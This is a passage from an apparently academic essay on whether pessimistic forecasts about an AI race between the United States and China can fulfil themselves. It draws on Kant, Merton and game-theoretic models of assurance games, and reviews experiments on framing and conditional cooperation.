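Later in the appendix Kant makes the stronger claim that a pessimistic theory can cause harm. He says that political moralists deserve no hearing, because such a theory "may itself occasion the evil which it prophesies". He is discussing how a people forms a state here, and he explains only that the theory classes human beings with machines and makes them wretched in their own eyes. He does not describe how it would cause a treaty to fail. But the appendix also covers relations between states, and his argument extends easily to them. Rulers who are sure that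 no foreign government keeps its word will not build institutions that depend on such promises.

### The duty to try

Two years earlier, in *Theory and Practice*, Kant had asked whether the evidence of history could release anyone from working for peace. He was answering Mendelssohn, who had claimed in *Jerusalem* (1783) that individuals make progress but humanity as a whole only sways back and forth. Mendelssohn died before Kant answered him, and Merritt, in *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*, describes the passage as a reply to a dead friend.

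Kant replied that each generation has a duty to act so that the next will be better, and that this duty stands unless someone shows improvement to be impossible, even if history gives reason to doubt success. He added that people do not abandon even a technical aim merely because it has not succeeded so far, and gave the example of travel by balloon, which was then ten years old. He also argued that Mendelssohn's own hard work for the enlightenment of his people made little sense unless Mendelssohn hoped that others would continue it.

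The argument assumes that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. If peace were impossible, there would be no duty to seek it, so anyone who denies the duty has to prove that peace is impossible, and a list of failures does not prove that. This is a good answer to people who say that states cannot cooperate, but it gives a government little guidance about what to do next. *Duty, nature, right*, an article on the exchange, judges Kant's reply incomplete because he insists on the duty without settling how individuals might act on it. The risk of trying also varies. A teacher loses little if the enlightenment he works for never comes, but a state that gives up a weapon in the hope of peace may lose its independence if peace does not follow.

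### The argument in its modern form

The sociologist Merton (1948) named the general idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Such a prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", and people who accept it then behave in a way that makes it true. The prophet then cites what happened as proof that he was right from the start. Merton's main illustration is an imaginary solvent bank in 1932. Depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He also mentions two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it.

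Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows the definition by requiring that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a teacher expects students to do well, and they would have done equally well without that expectation, the teacher merely predicted their success. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief reflected the facts when it created them.

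The political scientist Alexander Wendt explained why relations between states might work like this. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he accepted that no authority stands above states but denied that this alone makes them rivals. He argued that states learn whom to fear from how they have treated one another. British missiles worried Americans far less than Soviet missiles did, although both could destroy American cities. If two states begin with no history and one of them arms, the other may take this as a threat and arm in reply, and after enough rounds the rivalry seems inevitable. Wendt did not think that states could simply decide to trust one another, because established expectations are hard to change and a single predatory state can force the others to rely on themselves.

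Applied to powerful technologies, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whether governments succeed in limiting a powerful technology depends partly on what they expect one another to do.
2. At the outset an agreement is achievable. If enough governments expected restraint and acted on that expectation, they would get it.
3. Influential officials and advisers nevertheless say that agreement is impossible.
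4. Governments that believe them prepare to race and neglect the work that an agreement would need.
5. Other governments see these preparations and decide that they must race too.
6. No agreement results, and the sceptics cite its absence as proof that they were right.

If all six premises are true, the sceptics' claim that agreement was impossible was false when they made it, and it helped cause the failure. The argument depends most on premise 2, which corresponds to Merton's requirement that the original belief be false. Showing that many people are pessimistic does not establish this premise, because widespread pessimism can be correct, as it was when depositors in 1932 ran from banks that really were insolvent.

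### How an expectation becomes a race

Governments that expect no treaty have little reason to fund ways of verifying one. Verification takes years to develop, so when a crisis makes leaders willing to negotiate, their advisers may correctly tell them that nobody can check compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if states could check compliance almost in real time, a sudden breach would benefit a state only if it could complete the decisive step very quickly, perhaps within hours. No state will have checks that fast unless somebody funds the research long before a treaty is signed.

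Preparations for a race also alarm the other side. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended that the United States race for artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that the race had begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing a race. They add that racing encourages secrecy, which would leave each government with less evidence to correct its fears.

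Negotiators who expect a refusal have no reason to offer major concessions. They may demand that the other side give up its best programme first, mainly so that their own public will blame the other side when the talks collapse. The other government can see that the proposal is not serious and responds with a similar one. Both can later cite the failed talks as evidence that cooperation was impossible, although neither has learned what the other would have accepted.

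States outside the rivalry also have reasons not to join an agreement. A country that makes equipment for chip factories would lose sales by enforcing export limits, and it will not accept that loss for an agreement it expects to fail. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is vulnerable to this problem, because each large importer that stays out remains a market for uncertified goods, which gives other states less reason to join.

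These effects are plausible, but all of them could have causes other than pessimism. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in competitive policies. A firm that wants subsidies and light regulation may talk about China because the argument works in Washington, and would look for another if it stopped working. Biggs raises the same doubt about Merton's account of racial discrimination. White Americans may have claimed that black Americans were less intelligent to justify a hatred they already felt. If so, correcting the belief would not have improved schools. The objection from self-fulfilling pessimism applies to governments that race because they expect others to race, but much less to those that want to win for other reasons, like Kant's conqueror.

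### When belief decides the outcome

Trust made no difference in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but changing one payoff turns it into an assurance game. Suppose a state that races alone gets 3 instead of 5, because it risks a serious accident or loses the trade and shared research that a treaty would have brought.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
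| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, since 4 is more than 3. If B races, A still does better to race. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will show restraint. A can expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 2/3. (The risk of an accident would also reduce the value of joint racing and so lower the threshold. Leaving that value at 2 is the more cautious assumption.)

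Two governments that each see a 70% chance of the other holding back will both hold back, and both will find that they were right to. If each puts the chance at 60%, both will race and feel equally well justified. The technology and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so this game passes Biggs's test. An adviser who talks both governments down from 70% to 60% has caused the race he predicted. Pessimism in one government is enough to start a race. If only A becomes pessimistic, A races, B gets nothing, and B has good reason to race the next time.

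Verification can help even if it does not change either side's opinion of the other. Suppose early warning gives a restrained state time to protect itself, so that restraint alone is worth 1 instead of 0. A can then expect 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from restraint, and the threshold falls to 1/2. Two governments that each see a 60% chance of restraint by the other would have raced before, but will now hold back.

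With the earlier payoffs of 5 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone, racing is the better choice at every value of p. Early warning alone would not change that, because it raises the value of restraint only to 1 + 3p, while racing is worth 2 + 3p. Pessimists are therefore not to blame for a race of this kind. Preventing one requires changing the payoffs, for instance with the penalties that Brundage suggests.

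Even in an assurance game, the threshold can be higher than the trust states ordinarily have in each other. It equals L/(L + G), where L is what a state loses by holding back when the other races, and G is what it gains by holding back when the other does too. In the table, L is 2 and G is 1, so the threshold is about 67%. With the earlier value of −20 for conquest, L would be 22 and the threshold about 96%.

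Adding more states has a similar effect. Suppose there are ten, and if any one races, those that hold back get nothing. For restraint to be the better choice, a state needs more than a 2/3 chance that all nine others will hold back. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 96% sure that each of them will.

Belief therefore decides the outcome only when the payoffs make trust worthwhile and the governments are close to the level of confidence at which they would switch between racing and cooperating. A single speech will not make a government race if it is 95% sure its rival will cooperate, or persuade it to disarm if it is only 10% sure.

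### Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They begin with two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of racing: that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They try to show that anyone who accepts these assumptions should want to avoid the race, but they do not defend them.

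The advantage would threaten a rival's survival, so the rival would have reason to steal the project's results or attack it before it was finished. The leader would lose its lead if the theft worked, and would have to fear an attack if it failed. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none helps the case for racing. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then the leader has nobody to race. The leader might keep its progress secret, but a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could slow down for safety.

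If a decisive advantage is possible, loss of control is also more likely. A system could overpower every other military, including whatever AI those militaries had by then, only if its abilities improved extremely fast, and fast improvement leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it great power over their own country.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They rank the outcomes in the same order as the table above: joint restraint, racing alone, joint racing, restraint alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma instead. Its model measures a country's security by the country's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that loses capability by slowing down for safety also loses security by definition. The formula omits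 the danger of losing control of AI because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as a more distant one. The two sides therefore disagree about what governments fear, and game theory cannot settle that question.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. From their text, they evidently mean the reverse, with 0 for the state that holds back and 2 for the state that races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is then worth 10p and racing 1 + p, so a state should hold back if it thinks p is greater than 1/9. This would support their view that verification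 could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

A worked example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. By the same reasoning, it would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would stop too. They use the example to show that a state may accept a danger to all humanity when it sees a likelier threat to its own survival, and they make their case for cooperation separately. An agreement might give the United States that confidence, but raising a government's confidence above 90% takes much better inspectors than raising it above 11%.

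Katzke and Futerman also claim that both countries would prefer not to develop superintelligence if the chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval were "non-negligible". But a non-negligible chance is not enough by itself, because the danger has to outweigh what a state expects to gain. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the chance of disaster had to be above 20% before a state did better by matching its rival's restraint.

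*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause, where a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The key variable is how bad a state thinks that loss would be, compared with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the states are equally capable, the contest is winner-takes-all, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each state then races, whatever it expects the other to do, if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pauses if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Whether the states trust each other affects the outcome only between these thresholds. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

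This is more useful than asking whether the race "is" a trust dilemma, because it shows that the same technology can be a prisoner's dilemma for leaders who think the danger is modest and an assurance game for leaders who think it is grave. It also distinguishes pessimism about a rival's intentions, which makes restraint harder, from pessimism about the technology, which makes restraint more attractive. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model treats the contest as a single decision and the danger as a known fact. But each government forms its own estimate of the danger, so rivals may be playing different games without knowing it.

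The assumption that states are well informed is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether it would be safe. A government that takes the danger seriously could hold back because it wrongly believes that a rival who doesn't take it seriously wants the same thing.

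Fearon's doubts about whether a nuclear power could be disarmed call the assumption of a decisive advantage into question. If he is right, states have less reason to race and their rivals have less reason to attack, which weakens both the case for racing and the case against it. A harder possibility is that the advantage would be large but not decisive and the risk of disaster moderate, because governments might then find racing worthwhile without facing the extreme dangers that are supposed to deter them.

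Katzke and Futerman agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the very largest data centres and would have no place in the economy until it was finished. They concede that better algorithms, or methods that spread training over many sites, could change this. The distinction is also less clear than they suggest, because the most advanced general-purpose models are already commercial products, and a company can improve them towards superintelligence without starting a separate project that inspectors could find.

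### When the pessimists are not to blame

Sceptics can reply that their pessimism is accurate. Biggs points out that beliefs often follow reality, and that some enemies attack because they are aggressive, not because anyone expected them to. The evidence about China is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But Roussel and colleagues report that in 2025 the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this as a reason not to pause. Alibaba's ambitions are not government policy, but Chinese leaders could adopt them. The public evidence does not justify certainty that China is racing.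 It also does not show that China would hold back if the United States did, and only showing that would establish premise 2.

Kant partly supports the reply that a rival can exploit unfounded trust. In the appendix he writes that nobody can expect a state to give up even a despotic constitution while other states threaten to swallow it, because despotism makes it stronger against them. It may delay reform, provided its rulers keep the need for it in mind. He also quotes the biblical advice to be wise as serpents and guileless as doves. So a government can accept Kant's duty to seek peace and still refuse to disarm on the basis of a promise. But Kant does not let it use the danger as a permanent excuse. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a government is waiting for a safe moment or never intends to act.

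One government's optimism also does not change what another has to gain. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state with a clear lead may find it best to pause while the state behind finds it best to race, because the leader's pause is its only chance to catch up. Greater trust by the leader would not stop the other state from racing.

Even in an assurance game, a government's officials may know that both sides race only because each expects the other to, and still be unable to stop. By Biggs's definition this is no longer a self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody is mistaken. It is like driving on the left in Britain, where each driver correctly predicts what the others will do. Publishing the facts can stop a false rumour about a bank, but it will not persuade a driver to change sides alone. Governments in this position need to move together, through an agreement they can check or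 through small steps that each can reverse if the other does not follow. Merton also doubted that exhortation would work, writing that good will cannot be "turned on and off like a faucet", and he expected little from educational campaigns against prejudice.

A gloomy forecast can also change behaviour so much that it fails to come true, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". Roussel and colleagues think that expert warnings about AI since 2023 have had some of this effect, because governments responded with summits and new safety institutes. That evidence is limited, since a government can found an institute without giving up anything in a race. The effect of a warning also depends on what it predicts. A warning that an unrestrained race will end in disaster gives governments a reason to negotiate, whereas a warning that China will never agree to limits implies that negotiation is pointless,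 and the action it is most likely to prompt is an American race. Aschenbrenner's essay contains both kinds of warning.

### Possible but not yet probable

The objection works best against people who infer from past failures that cooperation is impossible. If governments failed partly because they expected to fail, their record does not show what they could have achieved if they had expected to succeed. Kant's argument about the burden of proof leads to the same conclusion. Neither argument shows that cooperation is likely. Pessimism may not be the main obstacle, and governments that overcame it might still disagree about inspection or who should give up more.

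Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that governments will seriously attempt an agreement, and that the attempt would have a 30% chance of success. Without a serious attempt, there is no chance of an agreement. A forecaster who puts the overall probability at 5% is then correct. But if governments take the 5% as a reason not to try, the probability falls to zero. Merton's definition does not quite cover this case, because the forecast was accurate when it was made. The governments' mistake is to treat the 5% as a reason not to try, when that figure already accounts for their reluctance. A government deciding whether to negotiate needs to know the chance of success if governments make a serious attempt, which is 30%.

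Nobody can measure that figure for a treaty on AI. Experimenters can vary what players expect of one another, but they cannot rerun a negotiation between great powers. Even 30% would justify some steps, such as research on verification, which costs little compared with an arms programme and leaves a state no more exposed if talks fail. But permanently halting an advanced programme in return for a promise that nobody can check would be reckless at those odds if the payoffs were similar to those in the table.

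## Evidence on whether expectations change cooperation

The objection depends on the claim that governments would cooperate more if they expected more of one another. Psychologists and economists have tested similar claims on students, pilots and survey respondents. They have fairly good evidence that expectations change how individuals behave, but there is much less evidence about states.

### One game with two names

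Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. They told some players it was called the Wall Street Game and others that it was called the Community Game, but the rules and payoffs were the same. In the first round, about two-thirds of players cooperated in the Community Game and about a third in the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had picked students they thought especially likely to cooperate or defect, but their picks did not predict who would cooperate. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results. In both experiments, the people who predicted the players' choices underestimated how much the name would matter.

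The name could have changed what players wanted or what they expected each other to do, and only a change in expectations would support the objection. The economist Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues published a test of this in 2012, in which players again cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". But the difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own move, and also when the players moved in turn. If the word "Community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have had some effect in those versions too. The name seems to matter mainly when both players have to guess what the other will do.

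Later results are less consistent. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) reports that women responded strongly to the game's name and men did not, which makes the finding harder to apply to governments, since men lead most of them. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game with players moving in sequence and found higher contributions under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the original result. The difference again disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' beliefs about one another. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing, though players' preferences and beliefs both predicted how much they gave.

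The direction of the effect therefore varies, but the link between beliefs and cooperation is more consistent. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, by Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, further supports this link. Describing the same choice as giving or as taking changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma, but changed neither in the dictator game, where one player divides money and has no need to predict what anyone else will do. However, people who have already decided to cooperate may report a higher opinion of others to justify their choice.

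A game's payoffs also limit how much its name or wording affects cooperation. *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* (Isaksen, Brekke and Richter, 2018) found that positive wording raised contributions in the simplest kind of public goods game, where each contribution adds the same amount to a common pot, but made no difference in a more complicated public goods game or in a game about sharing a common resource.

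The experiment closest to diplomacy dates from 1974. According to the review of earlier work in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eiser and Bhavnani told some participants that their game represented international negotiations and others that it represented economic bargaining, and the first group cooperated more. This is an encouraging sign that ordinary people associate diplomacy with cooperation, but it is weak evidence of how diplomats behave.

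### People who cooperate if others do

Expectations matter even in a prisoner's dilemma played once for money, because many people care about more than the money. A player who would rather match a partner's cooperation than exploit it is playing an assurance game, whatever the cash payoffs.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common conditional cooperators are. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver, for a total of 1.6. Each student ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and 20 if nobody gave anything. A student who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

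Each student filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so students had a reason to answer seriously. They played only once, so nobody could gain from building a reputation.

Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when the others gave more, and 13 gave nothing whatever the others did. Six raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens and then cut back, and the remaining three followed none of these patterns. A forecast about the group could therefore change the contributions of about half of these students, but it would not affect the 13 free riders.

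The result has held up well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, reanalysed 17 later studies with the same basic design and classed about three-fifths of participants as conditional cooperators and about a fifth as free riders.

Even the conditional cooperators leaned towards their own interest. Only 11.9% of the entries in their tables were higher than the average contribution of the others. Fischbacher and colleagues think this may explain why contributions usually decline when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose that half of a large population exactly matches the previous round's average and everyone else gives nothing. The average then halves each round, from 10 tokens to 5 to 2.5. The players' growing pessimism is accurate, because contributions are falling. A hopeful start would only delay the decline unless someone also restrained the free riders.

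### Whether teaching selfishness produces it

Economics students are an obvious group for testing whether a forecast of selfishness makes people less cooperative, because their textbooks usually assume that people pursue their own interests. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students meet in groups of three and then choose in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Each player in a pair got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game reduced the gap to about 17 percentage points.

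In one version the players could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, although the choices were anonymous and nobody could enforce a promise. Economics majors defected 28.6% of the time and the others 25.9%, compared with 71.8% and 47.3% in the versions without promises, so the gap almost disappeared. This suggests that much of the economics majors' defection depended on what they expected their partners to do, and that a short conversation could change those expectations.

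Frank and colleagues also asked students what they would do if they knew their partner's choice. Of 31 students in an economics course, 58% said they would defect on a partner who was certain to cooperate, and 97% would defect on one who was certain to defect. Among 41 students of other subjects, the figures were 34% and 88%. The answers are hypothetical, but they separate the effect of expectations from willingness to exploit a cooperative partner, which choices in the game do not. Expectations made a large difference to both groups, and the economics students were more willing to exploit even when their expectations were the same.

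Frank and colleagues thought teaching was partly responsible for the economics students' higher defection rate, though selfish people may also be more likely to choose economics. Among students of other subjects who played without promises, the defection rate was 53.7% in the first two years of study and 40.2% in the last two. For economics majors it hardly differed, at 73.7% and 70.0%. Frank and colleagues also asked students at the start and end of a term whether a stranger would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether a business owner would report a billing error in his favour. Answers became more cynical in an economics course that stressed game theory than in another economics course, and more cynical in that second course than in an astronomy course.

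Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) replied in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that researchers should watch what economics students do outside such games. To do this, they left envelopes containing money in classrooms and found that economics students were, if anything, more likely than other students to return them.

A much larger test used data from Zurich, where every student decided each semester whether to give small sums to two funds for other students. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, analysed 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, while other students did so 68.7% of the time. But the gap already existed before the students' first lecture, and Frey and Meier concluded that self-selection explained it.

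In a later field experiment with the same funds, the two economists told some students how many others had given. Contributions rose on average when the reported number was high, which supports the laboratory finding about conditional cooperation. Students who had never given did not change their behaviour.

Recent studies disagree about whether studying economics makes students more selfish. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested 207 American students before and after a semester and compared those taking microeconomics with those taking nutrition. They found no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about how selfish other people are. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, cautions that no single study can settle the question. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics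 studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 business and economics students and found that they became less prosocial than a comparison group, and that the younger students changed most.

Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, compared 218 business and social work students in Berlin, using data from 2010. They attribute roughly equal parts of the difference in generosity between the two fields to selection and teaching. Their evidence on teaching is weaker, because they compared new students with a separate group about to graduate, and these groups may have differed from the start. The students also divided money without having to predict anyone's response, so the results concern generosity and provide little evidence about expectations.

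Selection therefore explains a good part of the gap, and teaching may add to it. The outcome most relevant to the objection is what students came to believe about other people, and the evidence on this conflicts. Frank and colleagues' questionnaires showed growing cynicism, while Girardi and colleagues, using a better design, found no change.

A smaller experiment on voting comes closer to testing the effect of a discouraging forecast. Frey and Meier report that, during a Canadian election campaign, Blais and Young gave students a 10-to-12-minute talk on a theory that compares the benefits of voting with the effort it takes. The talk lowered the students' turnout by 7 percentage points. The theory implies that a single vote almost never decides an election, so some students may have stayed home because they thought their own effort was pointless. An official who hears that no treaty can succeed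 might neglect treaty work for a similar reason.

### Willingness to act on climate change

People also seem to underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents estimated that only 43% of their compatriots would say the same.

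The belief that others will not contribute could fulfil itself if many people would contribute only when they expected others to. In a separate experiment in the United States, Andre and colleagues told people how widespread concern about climate change actually was, and this made them more willing to act.

But respondents did not have to pay anything, and it is easy to say yes to an interviewer. They may have allowed for this when they guessed what others would do. If a third of those who said yes would not pay, the true figure would be 46%, very close to the supposedly pessimistic estimate. People who are unsure of a percentage also tend to guess near the middle, so they tend to underestimate high support even when they are not especially pessimistic.

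The gap therefore shows that people misjudge what others say, but not how many would act if they learned the truth. It gives even less reason to expect that governments would sign an agreement, since citizens who would each give 1% of their income may still disagree about which country should cut its emissions first. A similar gap over AI would help a government that feared its own voters would reject a treaty, but would do little for one that feared a rival would cheat.

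### From citizens to governments

In a technology race, the expectations that matter most are those that rival countries have of each other. A security dilemma arises when states alarm each other with defensive steps and neither realises how its own conduct looks to the other. In *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics and found evidence of this kind of thinking in both countries.

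Scholars often recommend that rivals try to see the situation from each other's point of view. Kertzer and colleagues found that this remedy is less reliable than its supporters suppose and can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are threatened. Someone who imagines a rival's point of view may conclude that the rival is frightened or really does want to dominate. The experiment therefore supports the objection's account of how mistrust arises, but gives less hope that better understanding alone would remove it.

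In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. This suggests that the American public does not insist on a race regardless of the risks. But the question did not cover what respondents expected China to do, and someone who prefers safety rules in general may stop supporting them after hearing that a rival has none.

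Findings about citizens may not apply to governments. Officials have intelligence reports, legal advice and years of experience with the other side. They decide in committees, and they may lose their careers if they trust a rival who cheats. The dispute about economics students has a parallel here, because suspicious people may be more likely to choose a career in national security, and ministries may promote those who worry most. But officials also meet their counterparts repeatedly and can build reputations, which one-shot experiments exclude.

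*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compares 162 experimental treatments tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concludes that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. It attributes many differences in their attitudes to basic characteristics of the people in each group rather than to special expertise. So it would be wrong to dismiss a survey experiment merely because its participants are not diplomats.

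Still, an experiment on members of a parliament measures how individuals answer a hypothetical question. A state's decision on whether to halt an AI programme would involve agencies with different interests, and perhaps a single leader whom no researcher can survey. The stakes would also be far higher than the few dollars in an experiment. A message that makes a student confident enough to cooperate might leave a government that fears conquest far less confident than it needs to be.

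### Whether talk of an AI race produces one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early case against describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the dangers of the rhetoric from those of an actual race, and argued that even if no race is under way, talk of one can create insecurity and make it harder for governments to deliberate and work together. They proposed that researchers describe AI as a shared opportunity that needs international cooperation. The paper, written when the rhetoric was fairly new, argues carefully about what could happen but does not measure whether the rhetoric had changed any government's policy.

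Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, about the supposed contest between the United States and China to reach superintelligence. He blames the story mainly on American voices and warns that it may bring about the contest it describes. His evidence on China, if it is right, supports the claim that the belief was false at first, but it does not by itself show that American policy would have been much different without the belief.

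Other critics object to treating superintelligence as a national security matter at all. Some draw on securitisation theory, the idea that issues become security threats partly because influential people present them that way, and cite nuclear weapons as an example. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons during the Korean War but not in the 1991 Gulf War, because a taboo had developed in between. Scholars still dispute her explanation, but if she is right, governments can come to see even a decisive weapon differently without any change in its destructive power.

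The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 suggested different policies depending on how people described it. Calling it a Chinese advance suggested that America should hurry and tighten its export controls, while calling it the release of a powerful model that anyone could download would have suggested a common rule about open release. Critics of the security approach think American commentators gave far too much attention to the first description.

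These critics also cite Nathan Sears's 2023 thesis on how great powers had dealt with threats to all humanity. He found that they usually failed when they treated a threat as a matter of national rather than common security. This is suggestive, but governments may speak of national security most readily when their rivalry is already severe. If so, the rivalry could explain both the language and the failure, much as selfishness could explain both the choice of economics and the low contributions in Zurich.

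Defenders of Aschenbrenner similarly reply that his critics compare narratives and neglect incentives, since breakout would remain tempting however people wrote about it. They add that critics have to show that the security approach is worse than a realistic alternative, which might be an unstable treaty. That demand is fair, but the argument about incentives goes too far if it means that descriptions don't matter at all, because governments act on their beliefs about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the military value of superintelligence.

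### Telling a cause from a symptom

Race rhetoric could cause a race, result from one, or accompany it because the same companies pay for both the lobbying and the laboratories. Finding that officials who talk about a race also favour racing would not separate these possibilities, just as finding that economics students give less does not show whether studying economics made them less generous.

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American essays about a race to superintelligence that appeared years later cannot have caused that ambition. They could have contributed to a later decision to pursue superintelligence in particular, if China's leaders have made one. To test this, researchers would need to know whether Chinese spending and secrecy changed after prominent American statements. They would also have to separate the effects of those statements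 from the effects of American actions, since the export controls on advanced chips that began in 2022 gave Chinese officials good reason to respond, whatever anyone said about a race.

In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken fear may have started the expansion, but by the time it was corrected the programme had other supporters and justifications. If AI is similar, the best time to challenge an exaggerated forecast is before governments and companies have spent heavily on the assumption that it is true.

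Private records would be better evidence than speeches. If officials privately thought a rival was far behind but publicly warned that it was about to win, the rhetoric was an excuse for a policy they wanted anyway. If they were as alarmed in their secret assessments as in their speeches, and cited the rival's public boasts as evidence, talk probably did influence the decision. Governments usually keep such records closed for decades, so they would open too late to be useful in the current competition.

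An experiment could provide an answer sooner. Researchers could give randomly chosen legislative staff or retired officials in both countries the same facts about the other's AI programme, but describe the situation to some as a race and to others as a shared hazard. They could also give some participants evidence that the other side was willing to restrain itself. They could then ask participants what they expected the other government to do and which policies they would support. If the description changed expectations, and support for negotiation changed with them, that would be good evidence that rhetoric can influence the people who advise governments. The experiment would not show how much their advice affects policy.

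### How far the evidence supports each channel

The objection is most convincing as an explanation of why states outside a rivalry may decline to join an agreement. Their position resembles the public goods game, in which about half the players gave more when others did and many gave less than they thought the others would. A country that expects its neighbours to ignore export limits has a similar reason to ignore them too. But the same experiment shows that confidence alone will not sustain an agreement, because some participants free-ride whatever they expect, which gradually discourages the rest.

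The evidence also moderately supports the claim that negotiators who expect bad faith will get a worse result. Players who could exchange promises defected far less often, and when a game's name changed what players expected of each other, it also changed how much they cooperated. But the promises were easy to make, and the players had just spent time getting to know each other. Two governments negotiating over a decisive weapon would want much more than a promise, and each would know that the other did too.

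The surveys of Americans and Chinese support the claim that one side's preparations alarm the other. Ordinary people in both countries tend to misread defensive steps. The evidence does not establish that governments then race because of this reaction, since a military build-up may alarm a rival's experts because it really is dangerous.

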